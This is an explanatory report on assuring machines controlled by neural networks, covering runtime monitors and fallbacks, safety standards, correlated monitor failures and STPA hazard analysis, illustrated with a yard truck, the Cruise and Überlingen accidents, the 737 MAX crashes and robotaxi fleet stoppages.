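The truck's stopping distance is 3.5 metres at its full speed of 5 metres per second, but only 0.8 metres at 2 metres per second. With a margin of half a metre, the brakes come on 4 metres from an obstacle at full speed, but 1.3 metres away when the truck approaches a loading bay at the lower speed. A fixed limit of 4 metres would be easier to verify, but the truck could never reach the bay. The margin also has to cover the monitor's delays. If the monitor checks the scanner ten times a second, a truck at full speed can travel half a metre between checks, which uses up the whole margin.

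*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, defines the *recovery region* as the states from which the fallback can always regain control and keep the vehicle safe. Control should switch to the fallback at the edge of this region. A truck moving at 5 metres per second with a person 3 metres ahead has left the region, because the brakes can no longer stop the truck in time.

Some designers replace part of the advance verification with calculations made while the truck is moving. Before each movement, the system checks whether the truck could still stop safely afterwards. If so, the truck makes the movement and the system stores that stopping manoeuvre. If not, the truck carries out the last stopping manoeuvre stored. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that this approach needs no assumptions about the fallback controller, but engineers still have to trust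 the calculation, including its model of how the truck brakes.

One safeguard of this type already flies on US Air Force F-16s. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, performs a set roll-and-pull manoeuvre, and then returns control to the pilot. It protects against failures by the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious and whose behaviour nobody has fully assured. The system involves no neural network.

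### Credit under the standards

The F-16 example appears in an appendix to ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, a US standards body, wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft and calls the method *run-time assurance*. The standard adds one part to Simplex, an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor or fallback uses it. Designers must develop the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback to the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. The unassured part, which may be a neural network or a commercial product supplied without source code, does not have to reach that level.

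ASTM also requires designers to work out where the safeguard is effective. Let M be the conditions in which the monitor can detect dangerous behaviour, and R the conditions in which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe. Then:

coverage = M ∩ R

The truck's scanner might not work in dense fog, and its brakes might not work on ice. The safeguard needs both, so a designer who followed the standard would keep the truck parked in either condition, even though one of the two parts would still work.

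Other standards give credit for safeguards by letting developers assign different integrity levels to different components. Aircraft guidelines, for example, accept a complex level C channel with a simple level A monitor. ISO 26262 even allows developers to assign all of ASIL D to one element and apply only ordinary quality management to the other, provided the two are sufficiently independent. Under IEC 61508, the SIL 3 requirement in the yard would fall on the scanner, the short program and the brakes. For this to work, the monitor must be properly separated from the network and have its own sensor, and the network must be unable to send a command that bypasses the switch.

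The network still has to be fairly good. SIL 3 was enough in the yard because someone stepped into the truck's path only once in ten years. If the network steers towards people ten times a year, the brakes no longer count as a low-demand function, and nearly any dangerous failure in them will soon meet a person. Their permissible failure rate is then roughly the tolerable accident rate itself:

0.00005 per year ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

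That is SIL 4. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

Industry has less guidance than aviation on learned controllers. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes AI as a model that supplies information to a conventional algorithm. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that this description does not fit a network that helps control a machine directly. His example is a modified F-15 on which NASA used a network to adjust the commands to the control surfaces. The network driving the yard truck is more like the F-15's than like the information-supplying model in the technical report.

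### A robot arm and a lookup table

Between August 2024 and March 2025, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS worked with the manufacturer Hitachi to design a safety architecture for AI-controlled robots. The institute's project summary, *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, describes a simulated robot arm that moves a workpiece to a target while a person enters its workspace in various ways. A controller trained by reinforcement learning plans the arm's movements.

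The engineers began with a list of generic risk factors for AI and analysed how each could affect the arm. They then chose measures to reduce the relevant risks during operation, and classed these measures as self-protecting, self-monitoring or self-checking. Together the measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the controller. Fraunhofer IKS presents the envelope as an implementation of the architectural safeguards in ISO/IEC TR 5469, so the technical report can be useful for learned controllers despite Ladkin's objection.

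The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished the task safely, which reduced productivity somewhat. The summary gives no figures for the safety gain or the lost productivity. Even if 10,000 independent scenarios all ended safely, that would show with 99 percent confidence only that the failure rate in simulation was below about 5 in 10,000. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the design and notes that work on safety architectures for learned controllers is still sparse.

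Much stronger guarantees are possible when engineers know the right answer for every input. Next-generation aircraft collision avoidance uses a table of recommended manoeuvres, but even a heavily reduced version of one table needs more than 2 gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained small networks to reproduce simplified versions of these tables. They compared each network with every entry in its table and stored the correct answers wherever the two disagreed. In operation, the program checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if the input is not among them.

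The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and the list of exceptions corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The guarantee covers the points in the table but does not automatically extend to the aircraft positions between them. A more important limitation for other uses is that nobody has a table that gives the correct answer for every possible image of a pedestrian.

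### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose that the truck's network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the errors, the rate of dangerous failures is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Two fairly unreliable components would then give a system that fails once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous driving. But this calculation assumes that the monitor works as well during the network's errors as at any other time. A cloud of steam could hide a person from the camera and scatter the scanner's laser too. If s is the share of the network's errors whose cause also blinds the monitor, the rate becomes:

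10⁻³ × [s + (1 − s) × 10⁻³]

When one tenth of the errors blind the monitor, this comes to about 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times worse.

| Share of errors that blind the monitor | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 |

In the last row, even a monitor that missed only one in a million of the other errors would lower the failure rate by less than 1 percent. Engineers get more from making the monitor different from the network, for example by using another kind of sensor. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, design diversity is the established defence in nuclear plants against software faults that affect every identical copy. But programs written by separate teams can still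 fail on the same inputs, so engineers can't assume that a different design makes s small.

Measuring s is slow. To show with 99 percent confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would have to observe about 4,600 dangerous errors by the network, none of which blinded the monitor. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take 4.6 million hours of driving. Simulation can produce errors much faster, but only from causes that someone has thought to simulate.

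### Dangers that are hard to monitor

Monitoring distance works well in a fenced yard, because the truck should stop for anything in its path. It is much harder on a city street, where a car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about 17 metres to stop. If a simple program braked for every object within that distance, including people on the pavement, the car would hardly ever move. If the program ignored the pavement, the car would hit anyone who stepped off the kerb 5 metres ahead. The monitor would have to predict who is about to cross, which is the kind of task that required a neural network in the first place.

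Checking the network's output doesn't solve this problem. A monitor can reject a command to exceed the speed limit, but it can't detect from the output alone that the network missed a pedestrian, because the output is the same as for an empty road.

Engineers can instead try to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for each learned component, to raise an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. They also want the system to detect when it has left its operational design domain. A satellite receiver can show whether the truck is inside the yard, but detecting fog may take a camera and another neural network, which will also make errors.

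The committee describes novelty detection as "never perfect" because networks learn only the features that their training task requires. If every worker in the training images wore a yellow vest, the network might learn to recognise people by the yellow. A visitor in a grey coat would then look like ordinary background, and the novelty detector would not flag them. More varied training images help, but developers can't know that they have included every variation that matters.

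False alarms are another problem. If a detector checks ten images a second and wrongly raises an alarm on one in 10,000, the truck will stop without cause about every 17 minutes. Developers can make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the conditions it is supposed to catch.

To test a novelty detector, engineers keep some objects out of its training data and count how many it flags. The result predicts later performance only if future surprises resemble those objects, and the committee found that nobody can check this before deployment. The network's own confidence scores have a similar weakness. They should be calibrated, so that the network is right 99 percent of the time when it reports 99 percent confidence. But *GURU* points out that they become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check is most needed.

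Imperfect detectors can still be useful if the response to an alarm is mild. When a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee suggests slowing down and moving closer for a better view. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, and a real one gives it more time to react. Slowing down is probably a better response to an uncertain signal than full braking.

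### The Cruise collision

A fallback can also injure people. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. As a fallback, it then drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with her trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator an analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a collision, the taxi's software could make an emergency stop or move the car to the outermost lane, out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before this impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore selected the move to the outermost lane. A mapping error contributed, because the software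 did not register that the taxi was already in that lane.

Cruise intended the taxi to reach a "minimal risk condition" by pulling over. This is the industry's term for a stable stop after something goes wrong, though Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal. The taxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and was already moving when remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. Koopman thinks it should have waited briefly for their help, and that no such vehicle should move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath.

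Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the crash. The software carried out the fallback as designed, but based on an incorrect interpretation of the scene. Choosing the right fallback depended on the system's ability to locate a person, which had just proved inadequate, so adding a second response option made the system more dependent on perception.

A much simpler check on wheel rotation ended the manoeuvre. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, so one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, and the mismatch triggered a stop. The software had still not recognised that anyone was there. Koopman notes that without this check the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The crash is therefore evidence that simple monitors are useful, as well as evidence against complicated fallbacks.

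NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, announced a recall that covered up to 950 vehicles, and Cruise changed the software. A fallback needs its own hazard analysis, because the right one depends on the vehicle and where it operates. Full braking works well in a quiet yard but may cause a rear-end collision on a motorway, and an aircraft has to keep flying.

### Monitors that feed a live risk estimate

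The monitors described so far either trigger a response or do nothing. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, combined several signals into a running estimate of risk. In their simulation, a platoon of automated vehicles follows a human-driven one, and a neural network reads speed-limit signs.

A monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each new image with those in training images of the sign that the vehicle's sign-reading network has identified. If the difference is so large that it would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, SafeML flags the image as unreliable. A Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain events affect one another, combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It assigns probabilities to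 six states, ranging from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the "critical ML failure" state, the vehicle should stop relying on the sign-reading network and fall back to a limited form of adaptive cruise control.

In one case, the network misread a sign while speed and distance looked normal. With SafeML's flag, the estimated probability of critical failure was 54 percent, making it the most likely state. Without SafeML, the estimates under comparable conditions were 4 percent for critical failure and 42 percent for "fully safe". However, two of the eight flagged examples that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list were signs the network had read correctly, and they acknowledge that SafeML also misses some errors.

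The 54 percent depends on probabilities built into the Bayesian network, which the simulation did not check against real failures, so it is not a measured accident rate. The eight flagged examples produced only two sets of probabilities, one for each speed tested, so the estimate behaved much like an ordinary switch. Because SafeML compared colours, it might catch a dark image but miss a strange object in normal light.

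The monitor's records over months may prove more useful than its second-to-second estimates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a single snapshot before deployment is a poor basis for approving a changing system, and that monitors should record whether the original assumptions still hold. It also warns that a change in conditions can invalidate the calibration behind a monitor's threshold even while the system is still safe. If the yard truck's monitor flagged twice as many images after the company bought new uniforms, the site manager would have good reason to retest both the network and the monitor.

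## The case for analysing interactions among systems

A runtime monitor can stop a truck when that truck's own network makes a mistake. It gives much less protection when two trucks each behave correctly but create a hazard together, as in the yard where one stops for a pedestrian and hides that person from the other. Nancy Leveson of MIT and others argue that many accidents happen without any component failing, so engineers who grade and verify components one at a time don't find the danger.

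The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington State's car ferries stopped running because rental cars could not drive off them. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as their designers intended. More testing against the device's requirements would not have helped, because the requirements presumably left out ferries.

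The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was similar. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors on the legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

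### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, which is its information about the state of the process. Accidents often occur when the process model is wrong, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013). On the yard truck, the braking program's process model is little more than the last distance the scanner reported. If that distance is out of date, correct code will give the wrong command.

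The older approach is to divide a system into parts, analyse each part and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, with no feedback loops or other indirect effects among them. A brake valve meets these conditions well enough, but two trucks in one yard don't, because the position of one changes what the other can detect.

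### STPA in the yard

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, has four steps. Suppose two trucks from different manufacturers share the yard, each with a laser scanner and a short braking program. A dispatch program assigns their routes, and a supervisor in an office can halt either truck.

The analysts first decide which losses to prevent, such as an injury or a long halt in deliveries. They then list hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. "A truck is moving with too little room to stop before a person" is a hazard, but "the brakes fail" is a cause within one component. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, then inverting each one to get a constraint. In this example, the constraint is that every truck must keep enough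 room to stop before any person, including people its own scanner can't detect.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. The supervisor sends halt commands and receives the trucks' positions. The dispatch program sends routes and receives reports of finished deliveries. On each truck, the braking program controls the brakes and receives distances from the scanner. The drawing shows a gap, because the trucks have no link to each other and the dispatch program gets no report when one of them stops for a person.

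The third step is to go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas lists four ways, which the analysts can apply to the command "apply the brakes":

| Kind of unsafe command | Example in the yard |
|---|---|
| Missing when safety requires it | A truck does not brake for a person in its path |
| Given when it creates a hazard | A truck stops where it hides a person from the other truck |
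| Too early or too late | A truck at full speed starts braking with only 2 metres left |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A truck releases its brakes while someone is still crossing, or stays parked across a fire exit |

In the second row, the first truck stops for a pedestrian, as it should, so its manufacturer would have no reason to list the stop as a fault.

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. The second truck might fail to brake because its scanner is dirty or its program contains an error. But the scanner might also work perfectly and measure a clear path because the first truck blocks its view of the person. The first truck has already detected the person but has no way to alert the second. The analysts must also consider correct commands that have no effect, as when the program orders full braking but a valve sticks.

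These scenarios lead to new requirements. Suppose that someone could step out from behind the stopped truck 1 metre in front of the second one. With the response time and deceleration used earlier, and no margin, the second truck can stop in time only if:

0.2v + v²/10 ≤ 1

This gives a maximum speed of about 2.3 metres per second, less than half the truck's normal speed. The dispatch program could impose that limit near any stopped truck, or both manufacturers could make their trucks broadcast a warning. Either measure requires someone with authority over the whole yard.

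### Failure modes and fault trees

Engineers more often use two older methods. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), they go through the components, list the ways each can fail, and trace the effects upward. A brake valve can stick open, stick closed or leak, and each affects the truck differently. To build a *fault tree*, engineers start with an unwanted event and work down to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining the causes with AND and OR.

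Suppose that the unwanted event is "the truck does not brake when a person is in its path". The scanner fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. The truck has two brake valves, either of which can stop it, and each sticks on 1 in 100 demands. If the failures are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the probability is roughly:

0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is 2 in 10,000, well within the limit of 5 in 10,000 from the yard calculation. STPA can't produce such a figure. But this figure doesn't account for the person hidden behind the other truck. An experienced analyst could add a branch for a blocked view, since a fault tree can contain events other than failures. The method does little to prompt this, though, because analysts usually ask at each branch what could have failed.

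Leveson and Thomas say that many studies have compared STPA with the traditional methods. They write that in all of these studies, STPA found every causal scenario that the other methods found, and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. In some cases, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA took much less time and money.

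These are impressive results, but the handbook gives no counts of the scenarios found, and Leveson and Thomas have a stake in the method. A larger number of scenarios would be weak evidence if many of them were trivial or restated the same problem. The cases with a concealed accident are better evidence because the accident provides an independent answer to check against. A convincing trial would give several such systems to independent teams of equal skill, half using STPA and half using FMEA and fault trees, and count how many teams found each cause.

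In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticises AI developers for borrowing FMEA from hardware engineering. FMEA suits parts that have clear functions and random failure rates that engineers can measure. But a learned model's errors are systematic, and its design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Khlaaf recommends assessing hazards for the whole system in a defined operational design domain, and using further methods such as STPA or safety cases to address interactions among its parts.

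This argument is stronger against the failure rates in an FMEA than against the method as a whole. An engineer can usefully list "misses a person in a raincoat" as a failure mode of the truck's network and trace its effects without knowing how often it happens. But this analysis won't find cases in which someone is hurt even though the network's output is correct.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues coordinated instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping the two planes apart.

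BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, gives the Boeing's side of the last minute second by second. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, gives the intervals between the Tupolev's instructions. Together they produce this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the Boeing crew to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
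| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller's radar screen did not show TCAS instructions, so he depended on the crews to report them. The Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. In STAMP's terms, the controller's process model was out of date when he repeated his order.

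BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew acted against the TCAS instruction. Among deeper causes, it found that the air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. It also found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently.

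The technical standards for TCAS covered the equipment and its logic, and the equipment issued instructions that would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. More verification of either unit would therefore not have exposed the hazard. An analyst who drew the control structure would have found two sources of commands for one aircraft, and should have asked which one the crew would obey if the commands conflicted.

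It's less clear that anyone needed STPA to ask that question, and a better analysis does little good unless somebody has the authority to act on it. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. The aviation industry had seen the hazard but had not yet written one clear rule and trained every crew to follow it.

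### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both began when one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a value that was much too high. A software function called MCAS, which used only that sensor, moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

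*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure. To check this, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault. On the accident flights, that fault also made the control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

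Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains the assumption about reaction time. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to respond:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing considered that easy to correct. The first activation on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, which at the same rate would come to 2.7 degrees. More than 20 activations followed. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, which was meant for test pilots who know a fault is coming.

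Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and extended it to low speeds in March 2016. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots evaluate the extended function in a simulator and left the hazard rating unchanged. The panel found that Boeing did not add the extension to some certification documents, including the preliminary safety assessment. FAA staff who read those documents would not have learned the details of what MCAS could do.

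When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, the rules require it to assess what it changed and what the change affects. This requirement did not cover the sensor, because Boeing had kept it from the previous model and MCAS did not alter it. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, so following it was not enough to expose the hazard. The panel recommended that manufacturers also assess the parts that affect a change.

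Other rules might have exposed the problem with MCAS. One regulation requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use cockpit systems in combination, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to it. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a special review of this new use of the stabiliser. That review would likely have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

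The crashes are therefore weaker evidence for STPA than Überlingen is. An ordinary FMEA of the sensor could have revealed the hazard if engineers had traced a false reading through every system that used it, including the warnings. The panel found that Boeing had done several of its risk and failure analyses one change or subsystem at a time. STPA would probably have helped most by including the pilots in the control structure, so that the analysis covered their feedback from the start.

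### Fleets that stop together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some of the cars first sent requests to remote workers to confirm that they could proceed, and there were so many requests that the answers came late. The cars stood still while they waited, some of them in intersections and traffic lanes.

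Waymo (2026) told a California regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and required outside help, though not all were at dark signals. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. At about 5 pm, requests for help began to far exceed the usual number, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

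Besides the traffic jams, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

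Early in its deployment, Waymo had its cars ask for confirmation at junctions where the traffic lights were out, as a precaution. This is sensible for a single car, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The hazard came from hundreds of cars doing it at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each vehicle, but an invented example shows how suddenly a remote-assistance system can break down. If 829 cars each ask for help once every 30 minutes of driving, and remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, the fleet produces about 28 requests a minute and there is hardly any queue. If a power cut doubles the rate to once every 15 minutes, the fleet initially produces about 55 requests a minute and the queue grows. It stops growing only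 when 229 cars, more than a quarter of the fleet, are blocking the road, because the other 600 then produce exactly 40 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits nearly six minutes for help.

Stopped robotaxis can also block one another, as Smith notes some did in San Francisco (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent. After the Cruise collision, Koopman argued that the taxi should have waited for remote help before moving. But waiting for help caused much of the trouble in the San Francisco jams, so neither waiting nor moving without help is safe everywhere.

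Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In STPA's terms, these changes improve the feedback to the company and the process model in the cars. Marking a region is also a new command that affects many cars at once, so an analyst should ask what would happen if someone marked the wrong region or forgot to remove the mark after the power returned.

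An engineer following ISO 26262 would have looked for faults in the car, but Koopman saw no sign of one. Under ISO 21448, the engineer would have tested whether a car could handle a dark signal, but the cars did so thousands of times. UL 4600 comes closest to covering the hazard because it allows a safety case to include support services and a whole fleet. A conscientious developer could have used it to ask what happens when every car needs help at once. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that included overwhelmed remote staff.

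Another fleet stopped in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that nobody was injured. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026), and Beijing later suspended new permits. The police explanation, "system failure", is so vague that it's hard to judge which analysis would have found the cause.

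Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling Waymo robotaxis ran out of power in San Francisco's holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several stopped at flooded streets during a storm that November and Waymo paused its service. Waymo had fixed the problem with dark signals, but a different condition can still affect many cars at once.

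Integrity levels offer little protection against many vehicles failing at once, because they limit the average failure rate of one function in one vehicle. Suppose that each of 1,000 vehicles wrongly stops for one hour in every 1,000. If the stops are independent, about one vehicle is stopped at any time, and more than four are stopped at once less than 1 percent of the time. If a shared fault causes all the stops, the whole fleet runs normally for 999 hours and then stops for an hour. Every vehicle has the same failure rate in both cases, but the fleet could block a city's ambulances only in the second.

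### What system-level standards cover

Aviation has the most developed standards for whole systems. ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on methods for assessing their safety, were both published in December 2023. Engineers start with the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway, and classify what would happen if each one stopped or worked wrongly. They then derive requirements for the systems, and eventually for the software and hardware. The assessment includes the pilots' expected responses, so it can cover some interactions between people and machines.

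ARP4761A also describes *common-cause analysis*, which looks for events that could defeat several safeguards at once. Engineers check what is installed close together, since a leaking pipe above two computers could disable both. They consider outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. They check whether supposedly independent parts share a design error, a manufacturing process or a maintenance procedure.

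These methods can find many interactions inside an aircraft, provided that engineers connect their results. After the MAX crashes, an FAA advisory board asked Boeing for a top-down assessment of how MCAS, the trim system and the spoilers worked together. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing had to use this assessment to verify that its bottom-up analysis covered the relevant combinations of failures. Boeing also had to document how its aircraft-level and system-level assessments fitted together. A top-down standard is of limited use if reviewers can't see how the assessments connect.

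Analysis under ISO 26262 covers an *item*, which is one or more systems that carry out a function, or part of one, in a vehicle. Automatic braking is an example. Developers have to consider failures that affect supposedly independent parts of the item, and they can take other traffic into account when they estimate the danger of a fault. But other vehicles are outside the item, so developers treat their behaviour as part of the surroundings rather than something they design. This boundary is sensible for a human-driven car because the manufacturer can't control other drivers.

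The boundary causes more trouble when the other vehicles are automated too. In the yard, each truck manufacturer can analyse its own item thoroughly, but neither will necessarily analyse how the trucks interact. Suppose both manufacturers buy the same person-detecting network from one supplier. If the network misses a worker in an unusual coat, both trucks will miss that worker, so the second truck no longer provides an independent check. Neither manufacturer would find this shared weakness through its common-cause analysis unless the supplier told it who else uses the network.

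Updates raise the same problem within one fleet. An error in a brake valve usually appears in a few vehicles before it affects the rest, but a company can send a new AI model to every vehicle in one night. Releasing it to 1 percent of the fleet first would limit the damage from many errors. It would not help much with errors that appear only during a power cut or an earthquake, if that event happens after the whole fleet has the update.

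Responsibility for traffic-wide effects is the hardest to assign. A robotaxi company can analyse its own fleet, but not how its cars would interact with a competitor's during an evacuation. A city could analyse those interactions only if the companies shared details of their software and remote staffing. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, which suggests that a city would need legal powers to get the information.

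### Numbers, analysts and stopping points

The most common complaint about STPA is that it produces no probabilities. An engineer who has found a hazardous scenario still doesn't know whether to expect it every week or once in a million years, and cannot derive a SIL from the analysis. Without probabilities, a team may spend money on rare hazards and have less left for common ones.

Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random, so the probabilities in a traditional analysis are often unfounded. They give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The MAX's safety assessment also contained a doubtful calculation. For one "hazardous" MCAS failure, Boeing needed a probability of 10⁻⁷, and got there partly by multiplying by 10⁻³, the assumed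 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not the industry's standard approach. With that factor, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is enough:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

These examples show that estimates can be badly wrong, but a company with a limited budget still has to choose what to fix first. STPA helps somewhat, because analysts trace every result to a loss and can rank the losses. VTT (2023), a guide from the Finnish research institute, treats prioritisation as an extension of the basic method. A practical solution is to find scenarios with STPA and then, where possible, use fault trees or site records to estimate how often they occur. The yard's operator could count how often one truck passes another that has stopped, without knowing how reliable either truck is.

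Critics also object that the results depend on the analyst. This is also true of FMEA and fault trees, but STPA arguably leaves more to judgement because analysts must also decide what to include in the control structure. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal way to construct scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This should make two teams' results more alike if they start from the same control structure, but it can't show them that the structure leaves out part of the system. For example, a control structure with one robotaxi and one remote worker could look complete, but no scenario based on it would include a queue of vehicles waiting for help.

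It's also hard to know when to stop the analysis. The third step ends after 24 entries, one for each combination of six commands and four kinds of unsafe command, but the fourth has no clear end because analysts can always add another cause or another vehicle. A yard with 20 trucks has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Analysts can limit the work by considering types of truck instead of individual trucks, and by stopping when new scenarios no longer lead to new requirements. But a tired team may run out of useful scenarios sooner than a fresh one. It is far easier for an assessor to check that a developer has finished the tests required by DO-178C than to check that this analysis is complete.

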